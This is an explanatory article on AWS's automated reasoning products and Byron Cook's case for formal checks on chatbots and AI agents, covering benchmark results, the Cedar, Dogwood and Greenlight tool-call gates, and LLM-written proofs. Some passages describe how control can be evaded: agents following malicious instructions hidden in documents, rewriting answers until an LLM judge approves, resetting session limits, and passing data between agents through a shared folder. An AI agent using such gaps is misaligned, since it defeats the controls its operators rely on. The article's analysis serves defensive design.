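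The product wrongly approved an answer 10 times. An and colleagues divide this by all 1,689 decisions to get an error rate of 0.6%, which they report as 99.4% "soundness". Unlike the soundness of a proof tool, this measure allows wrong approvals as long as they are rare among all decisions, and a checker that never approved anything would score 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards abstention, so they also report the share of correct answers that the product confirmed, which was 15%. The product was right in 42% of its decisions, while rejecting every answer would have been right in 33%. The claim of 99% accuracy "at detecting correct responses" doesn't fit these results.

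A customer may care more about how often an approval is wrong. In this test, 10 of 179 approvals were wrong, or about one in 18. But a third of the answers in the test were bad, and a decent chatbot should do better. If 95% of a chatbot's answers were correct and the product performed as it did in the test, about one approval in 160 would be wrong.

The test also covered other methods. Some use a language model to read the document and judge whether the answer is right. SelfCheckGPT looks for inconsistencies between several responses from a model. LINC, like the AWS product, translates text into logic, but it failed to produce a verdict in 696 of the 1,689 cases.

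| Method | Wrong approvals (of 558 possible) | Correct answers confirmed (of 1,131) |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations | 10 | 169 (15%) |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 27 | 317 (28%) |
| Three language-model judges, all agreeing | 30 | 366 (32%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 49 | 622 (55%) |
| SelfCheckGPT | 118 | 976 (86%) |
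| LINC | 1 | 75 (7%) |

The comparison with the three judges matters most, because a company could use them without any formal logic. The AWS product made a third as many wrong approvals as the judges, but confirmed fewer than half as many correct answers. About 5.6% of its approvals were wrong, compared with 7.6% of the judges', but the test is too small to show that this difference is real. The product approves fewer answers in large part because it requires three translations to agree. With a single translation, its results were close to the judges'.

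Another experiment favors the logical approach more clearly. A language model rewrote each rejected answer up to ten times, using the checker's feedback. Human annotators had found that the document contained no answer to 14 of the questions. The AWS product eventually approved an answer to one of these, the three judges approved nine, and three other methods approved all 14. Repeated rewriting evidently gets an unsupported answer past a language-model judge much more easily than past a solver.

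Human review of the rules also seems to help. The team spent several hours correcting the translation of Ryanair's refund policy and compared the results on 62 test statements. Wrong approvals fell from two to none, and the share of correct statements that the product confirmed rose from 25% to 45%. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because some of the test statements had also guided the corrections. Only 18 of the 62 called for rejection, so a true error rate as high as 15% could have produced no errors.

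All these figures come from AWS, and outsiders can't easily repeat the main test because the altered dataset isn't public. An and colleagues also caution that errors made by altering correct answers may not resemble those chatbots make.

### Reliable answers for everyone

Cook (2025) argues for this approach in *Your AI strategy needs mathematical logic*, published in Fortune. He calls hallucination language models' "greatest asset" because it is how they connect distant ideas, but says it becomes a curse where the truth matters. Automated reasoning can make up for this, he argues, because it returns "I don't know" when it can't prove an answer. He says it provides rigorous proofs rather than probabilities or best guesses, and is inexpensive to run because its steps take milliseconds and need no specialized chips.

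This is a fair description of the solver, but the product also depends on language models. *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2025) examines how five leading models fail when they write formal specifications. It describes a "fundamental tension" between models that work by probability and a method that requires certainty. The translation also takes time. An and colleagues report that each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, because three language models have to run before the solver can start.

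Cook's larger hope is that everyone could get reliable answers about the rules that affect them. On The Cognitive Revolution, he gave the example of someone in Portland, Oregon, who wants to build a small house in the backyard. How close it may stand to the property line can depend on its height. A sensible owner therefore hires a local architect and has to trust that the architect got the rules right. Relying on a chatbot instead would be unwise, because its answer might be a hallucination. If a solver had checked the answer, Cook argues, good information would be available at any hour and "not just for the rich".

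He also thinks formal rules would be easier to challenge. A proof identifies the rules behind an answer, so people could point to the one they consider unfair. The city could then test a change by replaying old conversations and seeing which answers changed.

This hope depends on the product confirming many correct answers as well as rarely approving wrong ones. When the check comes back undetermined, a homeowner who can afford an architect loses little, but one who can't is no better off than before. An and colleagues tested the product on policies from six businesses after people had reviewed the rules. It approved 9% of the chatbot's answers at first and 46% after three rounds of rewriting, so a person would still have had to check more than half.

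### Unclear rules, conflicts and exceptions

Even a careful translator can't settle what an unclear rule means. Under Ryanair's policy, passengers may get a refund if their flight is at least five hours late, but it's unclear whether this includes people who took the late flight anyway. The airline can decide what it meant and correct the rules. An employer that formalizes the Family and Medical Leave Act can't, because the courts ultimately decide what the law means. The employer can only prove that its chatbot's answer follows from its own reading of the law.

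Rules can also contradict one another. The Ryanair policy first rules out refunds for passengers who didn't board a flight that operated, and later grants them to passengers whom the airline refused to let on. A human reader would take the second rule as an exception to the first, but the language model wrote them as separate rules, which made such a passenger both eligible and ineligible. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a naive checker could have "proved" both that the passenger gets a refund and that they don't. The AWS product looks for contradictions first and labels these cases "impossible". In An and colleagues' experiments, rewriting the answer never resolved an "impossible" case, and in cases like Ryanair's someone has to correct the rules.

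Cook sees finding such conflicts as a benefit. He told Software Engineering Daily that building codes pile up over the years and often conflict, and that now is a good time to find the contradictions and settle them fairly. Customers' complaints can also reveal that a rule the chatbot applies consistently is itself wrong, which he says is fairly common. But in *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust*, he told Werner Vogels that getting groups of people to agree on rules is one of the field's biggest challenges.

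Exceptions are harder to handle, because a rule can be clear and consistent and still give a bad result. AWS tells financial firms that automated reasoning isn't suitable for subjective decisions that require human judgment. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, gave the example of a long-serving employee who doesn't quite qualify for leave but whose manager finds a way to grant it. Kathleen Fisher, then director of RAND's cybersecurity initiative, asked which rules should leave room for discretion, and whether the language model or a person should exercise it. She also pointed out that human discretion can let in bias. Cook replied that rules can be ranked, and that the last one could be "go talk to your human", with the answer being yes if that person agrees.

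Such a rule is easy to write. The leave policy would become "eligible exactly when months ≥ 12 and hours ≥ 1,250, or Steve agrees". But the solver could then no longer refute the claim that the employee with 900 hours qualifies, because Steve might agree. Every refusal would stay undetermined until someone asked him, which would remove much of the speed Cook hopes for. A company could avoid this by limiting the cases Steve may decide, but it would then have to predict which exceptions deserve consideration.

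## Proof for AI agents and AI-written code, since 2025

Since 2025 Cook has argued that AI agents, which are language models with tools that let them take actions, need formal limits because they can act on their mistakes. A chatbot that misreads a leave policy gives an employee a wrong answer, but an agent might go on to cancel the employee's leave. Cook also argues that language models have made proofs about software far easier to produce.

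### Workers that don't fear jail

Companies trust employees with money and private data partly because employees have something to lose. Cook told Software Engineering Daily there are things he won't do because his employer can call the police and he doesn't want to go to jail. Agents, he said, "don't fear jail, whatsoever". The usual substitute for that fear is a person who approves each step, but someone overseeing a thousand agents writing code would spend all day reading and still miss things.

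Cook would rather have people define terms such as confidentiality and availability in advance. A tool would then check each command or program an agent produces and let it run only if it can't violate those definitions. The agent would otherwise be unrestricted. As with the rules for chatbots, people could review examples generated by a solver and test changes to the definitions by replaying past actions.

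Many such rules concern the order of events, so they need temporal logic. In All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI*, Cook gives the example that calls to two procedures, `p()` and `q()`, must strictly alternate. Suppose `p` comes first:

```
p  q  p  q      accepted
p  q  q         rejected at the second q
```

A checker only has to track which call came last. SLAM checked this rule in Windows drivers, with `p` taking a lock and `q` releasing it. For an agent, `p` might be "get a manager's approval" and `q` "make the payment", so that each approval covers one payment.

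One way to enforce the rule is to use a tool to prove that no run of a program the agent has written can break it. This is the approach Cook describes, but loops make it hard for the reasons given earlier. The other is to use a gate that checks each call as the agent makes it and blocks the first one that would break the rule. This is much easier, but the earlier calls have already taken effect. If an agent withdraws a customer's money from one account and the gate then blocks the deposit into another, the money is in neither account even though the agent has broken no rule.

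A gate also can't make an agent do anything. It accepts a single `p` even if `q` never follows. Cook also wants to prove that "good things eventually do happen", which requires reasoning about the whole system, including whatever takes over when the agent stops halfway.

### A gate for tool calls

AWS has built such a gate, Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, and announced a preview of it on December 2, 2025, in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more*.

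A language model can't affect the world by itself. Other software reads its output and calls the tools. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that this is the place for controls, because a model may ignore its instructions or follow malicious ones hidden in a document. The gate sits between the agent and its tools, and it refuses every call that no rule allows. The rules are in Cedar, an open-source policy language from AWS. One of the examples, in plain words, is:

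```
allow a bulk discount
    when the customer is Platinum and the order is for at least 50 items
    unless the order includes limited editions or seasonal specials
```

This rule takes the customer's tier from a login token that the model can't alter, but it takes the size of the order from the model's own tool call. If the model misreads an order for 6 items as an order for 60, the call satisfies the rule and the discount goes through.

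Cedar has no loops or memory, so its policies are easy to analyze in much the same way that Zelkova analyzes access policies. Suppose a company changes the rule so that it excludes limited editions only from orders of more than 200 items. The analysis shows that the new policy allows more than the old one, such as an order for 73 limited-edition items, even though the extra condition looks stricter. AWS has also used Lean, a proof assistant, to prove the policy language itself correct, according to Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language*.

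But Cedar has no memory, so it can't express Cook's alternation rule. In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to what the agent did earlier. Joseph Tassarotti, one of the three people who announced it, works in the group Cook founded. In *Temporal policies*, AWS gives an example rule that allows a sale of shares only if that stock and number of shares were approved within the past hour. As written, the rule would let an agent make the same sale twice on one approval, which strict alternation would forbid.

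Rules about history are easy to get wrong in other ways. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an agent that requests three $2,000 transfers at the same moment, under a total limit of $5,000. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three because none has completed yet, while a rule that adds up requests refuses the third. The history also covers only one session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier, so starting a new session resets the total.

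Dogwood had a larger drawback. Cedar's analysis tools don't work on rules about history, InfoQ reports. A company could have the gate enforce a rule about sequences, but it couldn't use those tools to prove what its rules would allow.

### Proving what agents could do

Greenlight, which AWS released in preview on December 1, 2026, seems to fill much of this gap. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* that a language model drafts rules from a company's procedures and its records of past tool calls. Automated reasoning then checks for conflicts between the rules and for routes to resources the agent shouldn't reach. Before accepting a rule, the team can see which past calls it would have blocked. CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), a Chinese trade report, quotes the analyst Frank Dickson as saying that the solver works through every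 order in which an agent could call its tools. The solver also checks for permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together.

AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, argued for Greenlight by pointing out that an agent that makes an error in 0.1% of its steps has only about a 35% chance of getting through 1,000 steps correctly (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*). The figure is closer to 37% if the errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task. But Greenlight can stop only errors that break a rule, so it would not stop an agent from booking a permitted flight on the wrong day.

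In *AWS executives* (Faye, 2026), Shawn Bice, who runs AI services at AWS, gave a more ambitious example. An airline rebooks 100,000 passengers a day, so an error rate of 1% could strand 1,000 of them. Greenlight suggested a rule that no passenger be left stranded, and proved that it holds. What this proves depends on how "stranded" is defined. A gate can enforce a precise rule, such as that the agent must not cancel a seat before it has confirmed another, but no proof about software can guarantee that another seat exists.

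Frank Dickson lists further assumptions, most of them from AWS's own documentation, which he praises for its candor. The analysis assumes that each tool's report of what it did is accurate, so the proof doesn't cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". A rule about one spelling of a name doesn't cover another spelling. The permission check covers the gateway the customer names and doesn't rule out the agent reaching a different one.

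Cook's goal for banks is harder still. He wants to prove that a bank's agents will never pass information between its consumer and investment businesses. Checking each action separately isn't enough, as three permitted actions show:

```
agent A reads a customer's account
agent A writes a summary to a shared folder
agent B, on the investment side, reads the folder
```

A gate that checks each call separately would allow all three. A proof has to cover every path that information could take from one side of the bank to the other, much like checking whether a machine on the internet can reach a database. It must include every agent and every place where agents can leave something for one another. Cook plans to confine each agent first and then reason about their combined behavior. AWS can confine individual agents, but Pogorelec reports that Greenlight's support for multi-agent systems is still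 only planned.

### Proofs written by language models

Cook's second argument is that automated reasoning has too few specialists. He estimates that there are perhaps 3,000 in the world, and says Amazon had about five people who could operate proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle. Language models can now do much of this work, partly because developers train them on large numbers of proofs.

A small program shows how this works:

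```
n := 0
total := 0
while n < 10
    n := n + 1
    total := total + 2
```

Suppose someone wants to prove that `total` ends at 20. The proof needs an inductive invariant, and a language model might propose "`total` is at most 20". This is always true when the program runs, but the checker rejects it because it allows `total` to be 20 while `n` is still 5, and another pass would then make `total` 22. Given the error, the model proposes "`total` is twice `n`, and `n` is at most 10". That is true at the start and stays true after each pass. The loop stops when `n` reaches 10, so `total` is then 20, and the checker accepts the proof.

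The model's mistakes do little harm here, because a wrong guess wastes only computing time. Carina Hong, whose startup Axiom trains models on proofs, described the alternative in Madrona's *Can We Trust AI?*, a live discussion with Cook. Without a checker, she said, developers may have 10,000 or 100,000 model agents vote on whether an answer is right, which becomes very expensive on hard problems. Lean instead returns either a check mark or an error message that the model can learn from.

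Cook says his specialists now run thousands of proof jobs at once and that their productivity has risen a thousandfold. He gave no measurement, and the number of jobs doesn't show how much software they verify. Finding proofs is also only part of the work. If deciding what to prove takes half the effort in a project, even instant proofs would only double its speed.

AWS already has proofs covering its policy interpreter, its cryptography and its virtualization software, including the Nitro Isolation Engine, which keeps customers' virtual machines apart. When an agent changes verified code, AWS can run the existing proof tools on the new version. Cook told All Things Distributed that this lets the company use coding agents with more confidence.

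For other programs, Cook recommends Strata, an open-source AWS tool that translates programs in languages such as Python, Java and Rust into a common form whose meaning is defined in Lean. A language model can then look for a proof about the translated program. This assumes the translation is correct. If Strata gets a detail of Rust wrong, the proof is about a slightly different program. Cook also expects Kiro, AWS's coding agent, to get ordinary programmers used to writing specifications. If specifications are the bottleneck, that would matter more in the long run than faster proofs.

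Project C2 uses the same combination of models and logic to find bugs. *Project C2* (Brooker and Kong, 2026) explains why testing misses certain errors in systems of many machines. When three machines use a method called Paxos to agree on a value, the steps of a single round can happen in more than 90,000 orders, even if no messages are lost. AWS tried the technique on 22 open-source projects and found over 800 bugs, some of which could lose a few bits of data and others take a whole system offline. The count is good evidence that the technique finds bugs, but it doesn't prove that the 22 projects are now free of them. AWS opened the tool to a limited number of customers on November 30, 2026.

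Cook works on these problems outside Amazon too. When Software Engineering Daily interviewed him in 2026, he still held his posts at AWS, University College London and DARPA, where he is a program manager. He called them "cognitively, the same job", which is to find something people think is impossible and gather evidence that it can be done. He also gave a lecture at Columbia University in April 2026.

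### What critics say

Cook agrees with the most common objection, that specifications are the hardest part. He said in the Madrona discussion that working out what should be true is "surprisingly hard", even for something as technical as the exact meaning of a Rust program. He says language models can help people write and understand rules, and correct them over time. Frank Dickson is less hopeful about the rules companies start with, since many exist only in binders, in the heads of a few veteran employees, or as exceptions nobody recorded. He says mathematics can show that a rulebook is consistent, but not that it is right. Garman also seems to expect customers to have trouble here. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) reports that he told AWS's consulting partners that customers "need your help" with these tools.

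Many harms are also hard to define formally. Shashi Bellamkonda, another analyst in the CBINEWS report, points out that a finance department can set a limit on refunds, but a person has to interpret an instruction to use good judgment with upset customers. Cook limits his case to questions with right or wrong answers, such as whether a building needs sprinklers or a payment is allowed. He finds it harder to see how logic would decide whether a poem is good or a remark offensive. He says the market for the first kind of question is big enough. That is a fair reason to build a product, but such questions exclude much of what people fear from AI.

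Safer tools can also encourage people to take more risk. If an agent's accidents become five times rarer and its owner then gives it ten times as much money to manage, the expected loss doubles. Cook accepts that people will hand over more to agents, and he wants them to decide where they will "let agents just rip". AWS sells Greenlight as a way to give agents more complex work. Whether doing so is worthwhile depends on how much the rules miss, which a company may learn only after it has handed over the work.

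Andrew Dickson (2024) makes a more basic objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. The essay disputes a larger claim than Cook's, that proof could soon provide strong guarantees against major AI threats. Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols, and physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. Even if they had, nobody could measure the starting conditions of a real situation accurately enough. A gate might be proven to stop an agent from ordering any toxin on a list, but the proof couldn't show that the chemicals the agent does order are harmless in combination.

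Cook is more optimistic. He told Software Engineering Daily that arguments about the world may come down to chemistry, which he called a formal system, and that his methods can probably help wherever "there's a formalism hiding down somewhere." Andrew Dickson has the better case on this point. A chemist's equations are formal, but they only approximate what happens in a flask or a body, so a proof based on them can be no more accurate than the approximation.

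If Cook is right about his specialists' productivity, progress in language models since 2024 has done much more to answer the complaint that proofs cost too much to be practical than to answer Andrew Dickson's objection. Cheaper proofs don't weaken his objection, because they are about code, whose rules people wrote down completely when they designed the programming language and the chip. Cook's examples of payments and data flows are mostly of this kind too.
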